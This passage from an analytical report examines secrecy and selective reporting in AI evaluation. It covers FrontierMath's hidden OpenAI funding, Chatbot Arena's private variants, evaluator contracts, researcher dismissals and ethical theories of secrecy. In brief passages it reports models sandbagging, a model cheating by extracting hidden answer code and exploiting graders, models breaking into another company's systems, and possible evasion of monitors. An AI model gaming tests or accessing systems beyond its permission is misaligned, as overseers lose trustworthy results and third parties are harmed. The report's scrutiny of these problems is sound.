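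Trump announced an AI task force five days later. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) names the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission as its leaders. The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), so its report would be due around the start of February 2027.

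The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the task force met the six signatories: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company should form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January, each company should have minimum standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

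The White House published these commitments, so the public can check whether each company hires an auditor on time. It will be harder to find out what the auditor learns, because the announced commitments set no date for finishing an audit and do not require anyone to publish the results. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, quotes the aim of ensuring that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". An auditor would need to see a company's internal models to judge that.

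## Secret tests and selective reporting of results

The auditors that six AI companies have promised to hire will depend heavily on test results. A test works best if the developer hasn't seen the questions, which is a good reason to keep some tests secret. But secrecy makes it easier for a developer to run a test many times and publish only the best result.

### Reasons to hide the questions

AI models learn from large amounts of text, much of it from the internet. If a test's questions and answers are online, a model may learn them in training, and its score will then partly measure memory. This can happen without the developer intending or noticing it.

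A developer can also make a test score misleading without training on the test. Suppose a team tries a hundred small changes to a model, runs the test after each one and keeps the changes that raise the score. Some of those changes will help on this test but do little for other problems. A comment on *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* makes this point about a mathematics test that OpenAI could run whenever it wanted.

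Some test questions are dangerous to publish. A good test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon has to include hard questions about making one, along with the correct answers. The US government has classified its hacking benchmarks, perhaps partly for the same reason.

A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test, and a published test is easier to recognise. It might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was often aware of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. Keeping a test secret only partly solves this problem, because a model can still guess from an artificial-looking task that someone is testing it.

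In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In another, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests that would grade its work. METR detected more cheating from this model than from any other public model it had tested with the same software. Testers therefore now have to hide the answers from the model during the test, as well as from its developer beforehand.

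### Who has to be trusted with a held-out test

A held-out test is a set of questions that a custodian keeps from developers so that they can't train models on them. The custodian sends each question to the model, grades the reply against a private answer key and publishes the total score.

Using a secret test can reveal it to the developer of the model being tested. Most leading models run only on their developers' servers, so the developer receives every question the first time the test is used. It could save the questions and have its staff, or a later model, work out the answers. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company gives outside testers "zero-data retention where needed", a promise not to keep what they send, but outsiders can't easily check this. The test's custodian could avoid the problem by running the model on its own computers,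 but the developer would then have to trust the custodian with the model's weights, which are worth far more than the test.

The custodian must also be independent of the companies it tests, or at least open about its ties to them.

### FrontierMath and its undisclosed owner

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, owned its 300 core problems, and had access to the solutions. But readers could reasonably assume that no AI company had the problems, because they were unpublished.

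According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, the group's contract required OpenAI's permission before it could publicly reveal the company's involvement. Epoch AI says it asked for permission before the November announcement but received it only shortly before OpenAI presented its o3 model in December. The forum user bruce noted that a version of the FrontierMath paper dated 20 December thanked OpenAI for its support. Epoch AI did not explain that OpenAI owned the problems and could see the answers until January 2025, after contributors and others had complained.

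Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know who was paying for the work, and some might have refused to help if they had. The contract doesn't excuse this, because Epoch AI says it was always free to tell them that the sponsor was an AI company. Keeping this from them also did nothing to prevent the problems from leaking.

The arrangement mattered because OpenAI had announced that o3 solved about 25% of the problems. Romer's *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* quotes Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, confirming that OpenAI had the dataset and had tested o3 itself, and that Epoch AI had not yet verified the result. Epoch AI's staff said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and an OpenAI employee said the company had not used them to guide o3's development. Nobody seems to have shown otherwise, but a verbal promise from a customer to its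 contractor is weak protection for a test that the public is supposed to trust.

Epoch AI's remedy was to set aside 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive, though the set was still unfinished in January. A model that had learned the answers to the other 250 should do noticeably worse on these 50. But the comparison is fairly crude. If a model solves 25% of both sets without having seen the answers, its score will typically vary through luck by about 6 percentage points on the 50 problems and about 3 on the 250. A gap of less than about 13 points could therefore easily be chance. The held-out set would expose a model that had memorised most of the answers, but it could miss one with a smaller unfair advantage.

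OpenAI would still see the 50 questions, just not the solutions. Withholding the solutions was a reasonable safeguard when no model could solve most of the problems. It protects much less now that AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis, because a developer's best model could probably write the missing solutions.

Under the contract, Epoch AI may test any company's model and publish the result, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else, so OpenAI was the only developer that could practise on the test in private. Other developers' scores may therefore have been more trustworthy than OpenAI's, though readers in November 2024 had no reason to think so.

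### Choosing the best of 27 models

Chatbot Arena is a public website where a user types a request, sees replies from two anonymous AI models and votes for the better one. The site uses a statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model to convert the votes into a score for each AI model, adjusted for the strength of its opponents. Companies advertise high places on the leaderboard based on these scores, and news outlets report them.

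Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies tested many private versions of a model on the site before choosing which to release. They combined records of 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 providers. To identify unreleased models, they collected votes from the site between January and March 2025, along with models' answers about their identity. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and ten from Google. Meta had another 16 on the site's separate leaderboard for images. They found none from academic laboratories.

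Testing several versions is normal engineering, but reporting only the best score inflates the published result. Suppose a company submits 27 equally good variants, and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. The largest of 27 such errors is, on average, 2.0 standard deviations above zero, so the top-scoring variant will look about 20 points better than it is.

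| Equally good variants tested | Average inflation if the random error is 10 points | If it is 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 11.6 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 15.4 | 7.7 |
| 27 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| 50 | 22.5 | 11.2 |

The first few extra variants do most of the damage. Going from one to five adds more than going from five to 50.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by submitting two identical copies of a small model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other companies' models ranked between them. They then submitted two versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097.

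LMArena, which runs the site, objected to much of the study in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that any provider could test private variants if there was room, under a policy published in March 2024. It also said it had helped Cohere, where several of the study's researchers worked, test nine. Singh and colleagues had disclosed that Cohere competes on the leaderboard and that they submitted private variants for the experiment. LMArena added that the scores of the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the difference between them was noise. That is correct, but a company allowed to publish only the higher score would still gain 17 points from the noise.

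LMArena's best objection is about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation, and they report the gain as about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena replied that these numbers depend on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. LMArena estimates that the inflation is about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and that it shrinks as new votes arrive.

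The two sides disagree less than they seem to. If testing 50 variants inflates a score by 11 points, the random error is about 5 points, as in the last row of the table. The margins of error for Singh and colleagues' identical copies imply an error of 10 or 11 points. At the time, the site listed a model that a company had tested before release once the model had 2,000 votes. If the error is 5 points at 3,000 votes, it should be about 6 at 2,000, and the best of 27 equal variants would gain about 12 points. That is much less than 100 points, but it could still move a model past a few competitors.

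Real variants differ in ability, so some of the winner's lead will be genuine. If true ability and random error each have a spread of 10 points, the best-looking of 27 variants will score about 28 points above the group's average, and on average about half of that lead will be luck. This partly supports the operators, who, according to The Decoder, wrote on X that it was "a positive thing" if testing helped models match people's preferences. Testing does help the company learn which model people prefer, but luck still inflates the score the public sees.

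Meta's case also had a simpler problem, which was that the version of Llama 4 it entered was not the one people could download. In a statement that Willison (2025) copied to his blog, the site's operators said Meta should have made clearer that its entry was customised to please human voters. They then added the downloadable version to the site. More votes for the customised version would have measured it more accurately without showing how the downloadable version performed.

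### How much do hidden attempts matter on other tests?

On a fixed test, all the variants answer the same questions, so chance tends to raise or lower their scores together. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) calculates that 27 related variants may require the same correction as only 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how alike they are. This reduction probably doesn't apply to Chatbot Arena, where even identical copies receive different requests from different voters.

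Outsiders usually don't know how many variants a company tried. Yang and Chen ask how many hidden attempts it would take to make a published lead unconvincing. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, which uses fixed tests, they found that three attempts would be enough to make one third-place model's lead over the model below it statistically unconvincing, while another lead remained convincing under every correction they tried.

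Of 394 leads that one model held over the next, 391 were too small to be statistically convincing even if the company had tested only one model, so hidden attempts were rarely the main problem. Readers should mostly ignore a lead of one place, whether or not the company reported its results selectively.

### What evaluators may publish

An outside evaluator can correct a developer's selective reporting only if it can publish results the developer dislikes. OpenAI's 2025 account of external testing includes extracts from its contracts with evaluators. The contracts require evaluators to submit research to OpenAI for written approval before publishing it. OpenAI's confidential information includes the contract terms and anything evaluators discover by using an unreleased model, including their own results.

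OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and that evaluators' pay never depends on their findings. One of the extracts also lets researchers publish freely about publicly released versions. The company therefore has the most control over publication before a release, when a bad result could still change the decision to release, and over models it never releases.

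METR is unusually frank about these limits in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report. The informal understanding was that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR says the review did not change its conclusions or tone. But it adds that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". An earlier post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, says METR never meant to claim that it had audited anything.

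METR sometimes tells readers what kind of material is missing. Sato, a member of METR's staff, listed the omissions from its GPT-5 report as details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. He said that none of the cuts affected the conclusions. Readers have to trust him on that, but they can see that the list doesn't include, for example, a whole category of tests.

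METR negotiated better terms for its 2026 study of risks from the internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), none of the companies had the right to approve the final report. They could still remove non-public information about themselves, and METR promised to mention a removal only if it considered the removal highly relevant to the conclusions. A company could also leave unannounced until it had approved the use of its non-public information. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company left after seeing a draft of its results, which is the same selection problem as on the leaderboard, but with companies instead of variants.

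METR admits that its need for good relationships with the companies affected its judgement. It did not push back on every removal and avoided inviting obvious comparisons between companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little to do with its main assessment. Each choice is defensible, and METR stands by its conclusions. But the report gives readers less information for comparing the four companies' safety than METR has.

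Evaluators also have secrecy rules. METR (2026), describing how it protects confidential information, says it gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and lets only the researchers working on that model see its output. It warns staff that even denying they have access to a model can reveal something by elimination. These rules make developers more willing to share models, but they also prevent METR's staff from casually correcting misleading public claims about those models.

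### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

An evaluator's access also depends on people inside the company who are willing to answer questions. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI. METR published its report in late August 2026. About a month later, OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

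OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. OpenAI did not publish details of what the researchers had done.

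The researchers dispute this. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports the explanations they say they received:

- Korbak said the company told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said it had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it but they had not done so.
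- Balesni wrote that he believed all three had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term corporate interests.

They also denied leaking to The Information, a news site, concerns about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model. OpenAI told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI may have good evidence that it can't publish without revealing private details about employees or the sensitive information itself. Korbak could have been METR's authorised contact and still have told it something he wasn't allowed to share. But OpenAI has given the public no way to check its account, and the alleged conduct of the three seems to differ enough that the phrase "sensitive information" explains very little.

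The dismissals could discourage other staff even if they were justified. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, argues that if conduct that seemed normal last month is now grounds for dismissal, everyone has to guess what is allowed. Employees who have to guess will probably share as little as possible with evaluators. A written list of what each employee in contact with evaluators may share would protect both OpenAI's secrets and its employees.

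The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending or restricting its work with METR. That has not obviously happened. METR published another study of OpenAI's systems on 22 October, in which one of its employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the company's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. But much of that work may have been done before the dismissals, so it doesn't show whether METR's future access will be as good.

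### Comparing the remedies

One remedy is for developers to declare their tests and scoring rules before they have any results, so that a missing result would be obvious. If the list of tests and rules were itself sensitive, the developer could publish a hash commitment to it. METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much scoring rules can matter. METR estimates how long a software task can be, in human working time, before a model fails half the time. Its standard method counts attempts that involve cheating as failures, which gave an estimate of about 11.3 hours. Ignoring those attempts gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR published all three estimates and said that none was a robust measurement. A developer with no declared rule could have chosen the high figure to impress customers or the low one to reassure regulators.

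Declaring tests in advance does little to prevent selective reporting if the developer can run them privately first. It works better when someone else controls the test and sees every attempt.

Singh and colleagues propose that Chatbot Arena publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit each company to perhaps three such variants at once. This would let readers correct for luck, but it might also show competitors what a company was working on. Publishing the number of variants and their scores, without describing them, would give readers most of what they need while revealing much less to competitors.

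Arena's rules as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still let companies test private variants and withdraw them, though nobody can stop the test of a public model once it has begun. If a company later releases a private variant, its score remains "preliminary" until enough people have voted on it after release. New votes are a good solution because the luck that made a variant win won't carry over to them. But if the site averages them with an equal number of old votes, it will remove only half the inflation, so it would be better to discard the old ones.

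The best protection for secret questions is a custodian that no developer pays or controls. If only a developer will pay, the custodian should disclose this from the start and own the questions. FrontierMath would have caused much less trouble if its first announcement had included two sentences about OpenAI's funding and access. A custodian alone doesn't solve selective reporting, because a developer can still decide which custodians may test its model.

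Some information is too sensitive for any of these remedies, but a regulator could receive it in confidence. An evaluator could tell the regulator which passages a company had removed from a report, or that a company had left the study, without telling competitors. Congress has already had trouble getting such evidence. Casar (2026), a member of the House of Representatives, asked OpenAI for the logs of the incidents it disclosed in July. He complained that it had not released them and had instead pointed to material that included METR's and Redwood Research's assessments. Those assessments are useful, but legislators can't use them to check what the evaluators couldn't see or publish.

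Existing contracts might not prevent such reporting. One contract extract that OpenAI published allows disclosures "required by law or court order", provided the evaluator tries to limit them and keep them confidential. Under that contract, an evaluator would need OpenAI's approval to volunteer a worrying result to a regulator, but apparently not if a law required it to report the result.

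## Ethical tests for keeping a capability secret

Keeping a secret can be wrong even when a law or contract permits it. Philosophers and legal scholars have proposed several tests for when secrecy is justified, mostly with governments in mind. These tests sometimes give different answers when applied to codebreaking, software flaws and AI models.

### Announcing the rule instead of the secret

Immanuel Kant's test in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) is that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the rule behind it is incompatible with being made public. One of his examples is a large state that wants to annex a small neighbour whose land divides its territory. If it announced this, the small states would unite against it and the plan would fail. Passing the test does not prove that an action is just, since a state with overwhelming power can announce an unjust plan and carry it out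 anyway.

Taken literally, Kant's publicity test would forbid every surprise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) gives the example of a police raid on the mafia. The police can't announce the date, but that hardly makes the raid unjust, and they can announce the general rule that police sometimes arrive without warning. But Kant did not say how general the rule should be, and a vague enough rule would excuse almost anything. For example, "we hide our sources in wartime" passes the test, while "we will sink tonight's convoy because we have read the Italian cipher" fails.

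The philosopher David Luban suggested that when publicity would defeat a secret plan, this counts against the plan only if the people who defeated it would be acting at least partly on morally good grounds. Ultra is fairly easy to defend on this test, because the Germans would have changed their ciphers to win the war. EternalBlue, the NSA's hacking tool, is much harder to defend. If the NSA had announced the flaw that the tool exploited, the agency's targets would have installed a patch for a bad reason, to escape surveillance, but Microsoft would have written that patch for a good one, to protect hospitals and banks.

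Kant also proposed the positive principle that a rule is just if it needs publicity to succeed. The 90-day deadline for publishing software flaws fits this principle well, since the deadline puts pressure on a company only if the company knows about it.

Kant had an ideal, rational public in mind, whereas the political theorist Dennis Thompson wants a real one to debate the rules on secrecy. Thompson (2004), in *Democratic Secrecy*, points out that until recently even the American criteria for classifying documents were secret. *People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* identifies two conditions in his defence of secrecy. The secret must be necessary, and there must be "second order publicity about first order secrecy", meaning that citizens can debate what kinds of things their government may hide, and for how long, without learning the secrets themselves.

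California's law on internal AI models clearly meets the second condition, because legislators decided in public that developers could report some risks in confidence. The White House's unpublished framework for reviewing models fails it, at least for its unclassified parts. Britain's silence about Ultra after 1945 is a harder case, because officials could reasonably fear that any debate about Enigma would warn the governments still using it. But Parliament could have debated how long wartime intelligence should stay secret without mentioning cipher machines.

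### Secrets and lies

Sissela Bok's *Secrets* (1983), as quoted in Lee's *Bok* (2011), starts from the more relaxed position that "every lie stands in need of justification" but not every secret does. Bok argues that people need some control over secrets to make plans, protect their property and keep a sense of who they are. She does not think even individuals should have full control, because that would ignore the claims of people whom a secret might injure or betray.

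Companies and governments have plans and property to protect but no private self, so this defence only partly covers them. *To Tell Or Not to Tell*, King's 1983 review of the book, explains that Bok regards secrecy as a form of power and leans towards disclosure in public life. A state may hide some military information, but it must keep discussing in public which kinds it may hide. It owes that justification to the public, so agreement among the people who already know the secret is not enough. Those people may also judge badly, as did the German officers who kept concluding that Enigma was secure and had no outsiders to correct them.

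The British official histories are easy to judge under this account. They deceived readers by hiding Ultra's part in the war, and worry about German opinion was far too weak a reason to justify that. The search flights over empty sea, which hid Ultra from the airmen themselves, are harder to judge because crews took real risks for a reason their commanders had disguised. The deception was probably justified, since any captured airman might have talked. But it required more justification than Churchill's practice of letting commanders give orders without reasons, because that practice kept a secret without misleading anyone.

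Publishing only favourable facts blurs the line between secrecy and deception. QuoteProject's *Sissela Bok* attributes to Bok, without giving a source, the warning that if officials publish only what they want citizens to know, "publicity becomes a sham". A company that tests 27 versions of a model and publishes the best score has reported a real result, but it has still misled readers if it lets them think it made only one attempt.

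### Secrets that nobody suspects

Pozen (2010), in *Deep Secrecy*, classifies government secrets by how well officials hide them, whatever they contain. A secret is deep if a small group of similar officials hides its very existence, so that nobody else can question what they do with it. A secret is shallow if ordinary citizens know that they are missing something and can roughly guess what. Pozen, an American legal scholar, took the terms from the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele, who had used them for disputes between private parties. He treats depth as a matter of degree, with four measures:

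| Measure of depth | Ultra during the war | Claude Mythos Preview after its announcement |
|---|---|---|
| How many people knew of the secret | Codebreakers, liaison officers and a short list of recipients | Anyone who followed the news |
| What sorts of people knew | Mostly intelligence staff, commanders and a few ministers | Customers, officials, outside testers, critics and competitors |
| How much they knew | The public knew nothing | The public knew its test scores and some repaired flaws, but not the unrepaired ones |
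| When they knew | Most people learned in 1974 | The public learned six weeks after staff began using it |

People who know about a shallow secret can demand an explanation or take precautions. Anthropic had announced the programme, so critics could complain that it had given banks and technology companies a head start.

A developer's unannounced models are harder to classify. Pozen faces a similar problem with the atomic bomb. Americans knew that their government was developing weapons, but hardly any could have guessed that it was developing a nuclear one, so the programme was a shallow or a deep secret depending on how specifically one describes it. Most people who follow AI know that companies have stronger models than they sell. But if one of those models has learned to evade the staff who monitor it, that fact could still be a deep secret, and a general statement that "we test more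 advanced systems internally" would do little to make it shallower.

Kant's test, as amended by Luban, permits Ultra, and Thompson's might too if voters had approved of wartime codebreaking in general. Pozen's view counts against it, because he thinks deep secrets are especially hard to justify in a democracy. He objects that so few kinds of people could question how officials used the secret. This seems a fair criticism of how Britain and the United States ran their codebreaking, but not a reason to have revealed it during the war. Telling a few legislators from both parties would have made the secret less deep without revealing it to the enemy.

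The tests also conflict on the White House framework, but in the opposite direction. It is a fairly shallow secret, because newspapers reported its existence and parts of its contents, but it fails Thompson's test because the hidden part is the rule itself. A shallow secret can also be harmful or unlawful. Condon, another American legal scholar, argues that shallow secrets that conceal illegal conduct by governments receive too little attention. The public soon knew that the Commerce Department had sent Anthropic a letter restricting two models, but lawyers could not properly assess the letter's legality until they learned which powers it cited.

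### Who counts the costs?

The usual defence of Ultra is that secrecy saved more lives than disclosure would have. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, took this kind of reasoning further in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). He argued that an act that would be wrong in the open might be right in secret, and that this opinion "should itself be kept comparatively secret". He worried, for example, that if everyone accepted that some lies were justified, people would lose their reluctance to lie. But outsiders can't correct a bad calculation if they don't know that anyone is making it.

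Pozen accepts that deep secrecy can sometimes produce good results. He imagines health officials who briefly say nothing about a new virus because they don't yet know how dangerous it is and fear a panic. But this defence assumes the officials will make better decisions without outside advice and are pursuing the right goal. An expert on viruses has no special authority to decide how much panic is worth risking for an earlier warning. Similarly, Bletchley's staff were the best judges of how easily the Germans might change a cipher, but not of how much a warning was worth to Jews in Romania.

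Even honest experts can badly misjudge whether to keep a capability secret. British officials did so when they delayed using the radar countermeasure Window, though they had nothing personal to gain from the delay.

Profit makes the problem worse. Suppose that hiding a model's dangerous behaviour does outsiders 10 units of harm and 5 units of good, and earns the company 3. Secrecy is then 2 units worse than disclosure overall. But the company will keep the secret if it gives outsiders' interests less than 0.6 times the weight of its own, because it then counts their net loss of 5 as less than its gain of 3. Even a company that gives outsiders half the weight it gives itself will therefore make the wrong choice. Without the profit, any concern for outsiders would lead it to disclose. An intelligence agency can make the same mistake if it counts the intelligence it gains in full and discounts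 the damage to hospitals.

If those keeping a secret profit from it, that is a good reason to have someone else weigh the case for secrecy, though their stated reason may still be true. That person should also consider secrets together. *Secrecy and Access*, an American law review article about environmental, health and safety information, warns that balancing the interests in each dispute separately may miss the effects on the whole system. For example, one undisclosed incident at one AI company might tell the public little, but if every company hides such incidents, nobody outside can see whether they are becoming more common.

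Staff often speak more frankly in private, and companies sometimes use this to defend secrecy. Pozen argues that officials need to hide only what they say in a meeting, not the fact that they are making a decision. US Supreme Court justices, for example, discuss cases in private, and the public knows they do. An AI company could likewise announce that it is considering whether a model is safe to use internally, but keep the minutes confidential.

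Pozen also suspects that deep secrets cause more dramatic leaks, because someone who objects has few people to complain to. The anonymous employees who told a reporter about the dangers of unreleased models may be an example, though their employers' models were not completely secret.

### Risks that people don't know they bear

A decision based on adding up harms and benefits can still be unfair to the people it harms. Kirkus Reviews quotes Bok: "Secret practices protect the liberty of some while impairing that of others." The soldiers who would have faced tanks from a spared convoy did not agree to the risk, and asking them would have endangered the secret.

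The best reply is that they might have agreed to the general rule beforehand. Suppose that letting a convoy through gives 1,000 soldiers an extra 1% chance of death, so about 10 more are likely to die, while protecting the codebreaking saves 100 lives across an army of 100,000. For a soldier who doesn't yet know where he will serve, the rule adds 0.01 percentage points to his risk of death and takes away 0.1, so he would be sensible to accept it. If he later ends up facing the tanks, he has been unlucky, but the rule was still in his interest before anyone knew where they would serve.

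This reply works only if the people who bear the risk also share the benefit. Hospital patients could accept a rule that researchers keep an unrepaired flaw secret for 90 days, because attackers might otherwise use it against their hospital. They have much less reason to accept a rule that lets a government keep the flaw secret for five years. Companies have even less reason to accept a developer hiding that its model breaks into their computers. The developer might say that everyone will eventually benefit from its research, but it could do the same research after warning them.

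The keeper of a deep secret also has a weak basis for guessing what people would have accepted because, as Pozen notes, testing the guess would require telling more people. He would allow citizens to approve a system of secrecy in advance and judge the results afterwards. But he calls permission for a small group to act in ways that nobody else can discover or check "an abdication of collective agency". The later judgement is therefore important, and it has to come early enough to matter. By 1974, for example, many of the people affected by the secrecy around Ultra were dead.

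### Which kinds of openness are dangerous?

These tests mostly treat a secret as one thing, but an AI developer can be open about some parts of its work and not others. Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) separately considers openness about science, source code, data, safety methods, capabilities and goals.

Bostrom thought that more openness would mostly do good in the short term. He worried about the period when someone is close to building very advanced AI. If developers had shared their science and source code, several might reach that point together. The leader could then lose its lead by using any safety method that slowed it down. Openness about capabilities might have a similar effect, though he was less sure. Sharing safety methods and goals looked good to him in both the short and long term.

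The answer also depends on whose interests count. Faster progress might help people alive now who would otherwise die before AI produces new medicines. Someone who gives equal weight to all future generations should care less about a delay and more about avoiding a permanent disaster.

Kant's test works well for a developer's goals. A developer that planned to use AI to dominate everyone else would be like the large state in his example, because its rivals would unite against it if it announced the plan. A developer with decent goals loses little by announcing them, although outsiders may not believe the announcement.

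Later work has complicated the other categories. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argued that the case for publishing software flaws does not automatically apply to AI research. A programmer can often fix a flaw soon after learning about it, but society may have no quick fix for a new way of manipulating people. Reinforcement learning from human feedback showed that the line between safety and capability is also less clear than Bostrom's list implies. Later race models reach different conclusions about whether openness makes a race safer, which supports his hesitation about capabilities.

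Bostrom's categories are still useful because people often mistakenly treat different kinds of disclosure as one. A good reason to withhold source code does not justify withholding a safety method, and a company can publish its safety methods without revealing what its models can do.

### Is an AI laboratory like Bletchley Park?

People who defend secrecy at AI companies can point to Ultra as a case where secrecy saved many lives. The comparison depends on how closely the two situations match:

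| | Britain during the war | An AI company in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | A government answerable to Parliament | A private company under ordinary law and a few new AI statutes |
| Enemy | States with which Britain was openly at war | Criminals, foreign agencies and, in a different sense, competitors |
| Commercial interest | Very little | Large |
| Length of the lead | Almost four years for the main naval cipher, with a ten-month gap | Probably months |
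| Harm while hidden | Little from reading a message, though people suffered when officials did not act on it or pass it on | Possibly serious, because a model can act |

The comparison is most convincing for unrepaired software flaws. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it knew about many flaws that criminals could have exploited immediately, whether or not there was a war. It needed no special legal authority to keep them secret, just as a chemist who discovers a simple recipe for nerve gas needs no permission to withhold it. A developer may also have to decide what to keep secret before any government knows that a decision is needed.

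In *None of Your Business Ethics*, Caulfield (2021) argues that, on one approach to business ethics, companies have a wide moral privilege to keep secrets. If managers can achieve a just result in several ways, they have no duty to choose the one that involves disclosure. A company that can repair a dangerous model before anyone uses it might therefore have no duty to describe the fault. The argument supports secrecy much less when outsiders can protect themselves only if the company tells them.

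A defender could also argue that a short lead can matter as much as a long one. If a careless rival would cause a catastrophe with the same technology, even three months might be enough to develop a safeguard or warn power grid operators. On this view, a responsible laboratory resembles wartime Britain in the most important respect, because its temporary advantage protects many people who don't know about it.

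But Britain hid Ultra because exposure would probably have destroyed it, whereas most AI capabilities, such as a model's skill at finding flaws, would survive disclosure. In the earlier test, V > p × L, much of an AI company's loss from exposure (L) is the value of its lead over competitors. That lead may benefit the public if the company is unusually careful, but the company is a poor judge of its own carefulness.

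The companies' position is also weaker because a hidden model can do harm by itself, whereas an intercepted message had no effect until someone used it. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was still testing them. Hiding a model's tendency to do this would keep its possible victims ignorant, while the secrecy around Ultra was aimed at an enemy.

The difference in legal authority matters too, though wartime Britain's authority was a weaker check on secrecy than it seems. *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* argues that elections can work as oversight only if citizens have a right to information. British voters couldn't judge how Churchill's government had used Ultra, but they could still remove it, and did in July 1945. Most people at risk from an AI company's internal models have no vote on who runs the company, and their government may be unable to regulate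 it. A company also chooses whom to treat as an enemy, and could easily include a competitor mainly because it sells a similar product.

So the analogy supports hiding particular flaws, dangerous instructions and details that would help a thief, but it gives little support for hiding a model's existence from everyone or hiding its tendency to misbehave. The best counterexample is a capability that rivals would rush to copy once they knew it was possible, much as OpenAI reacted to the rumour about Navier–Stokes. The risk of copying could justify keeping a dangerous breakthrough from competitors for a few months, but a regulator that can keep a secret would still need to know.
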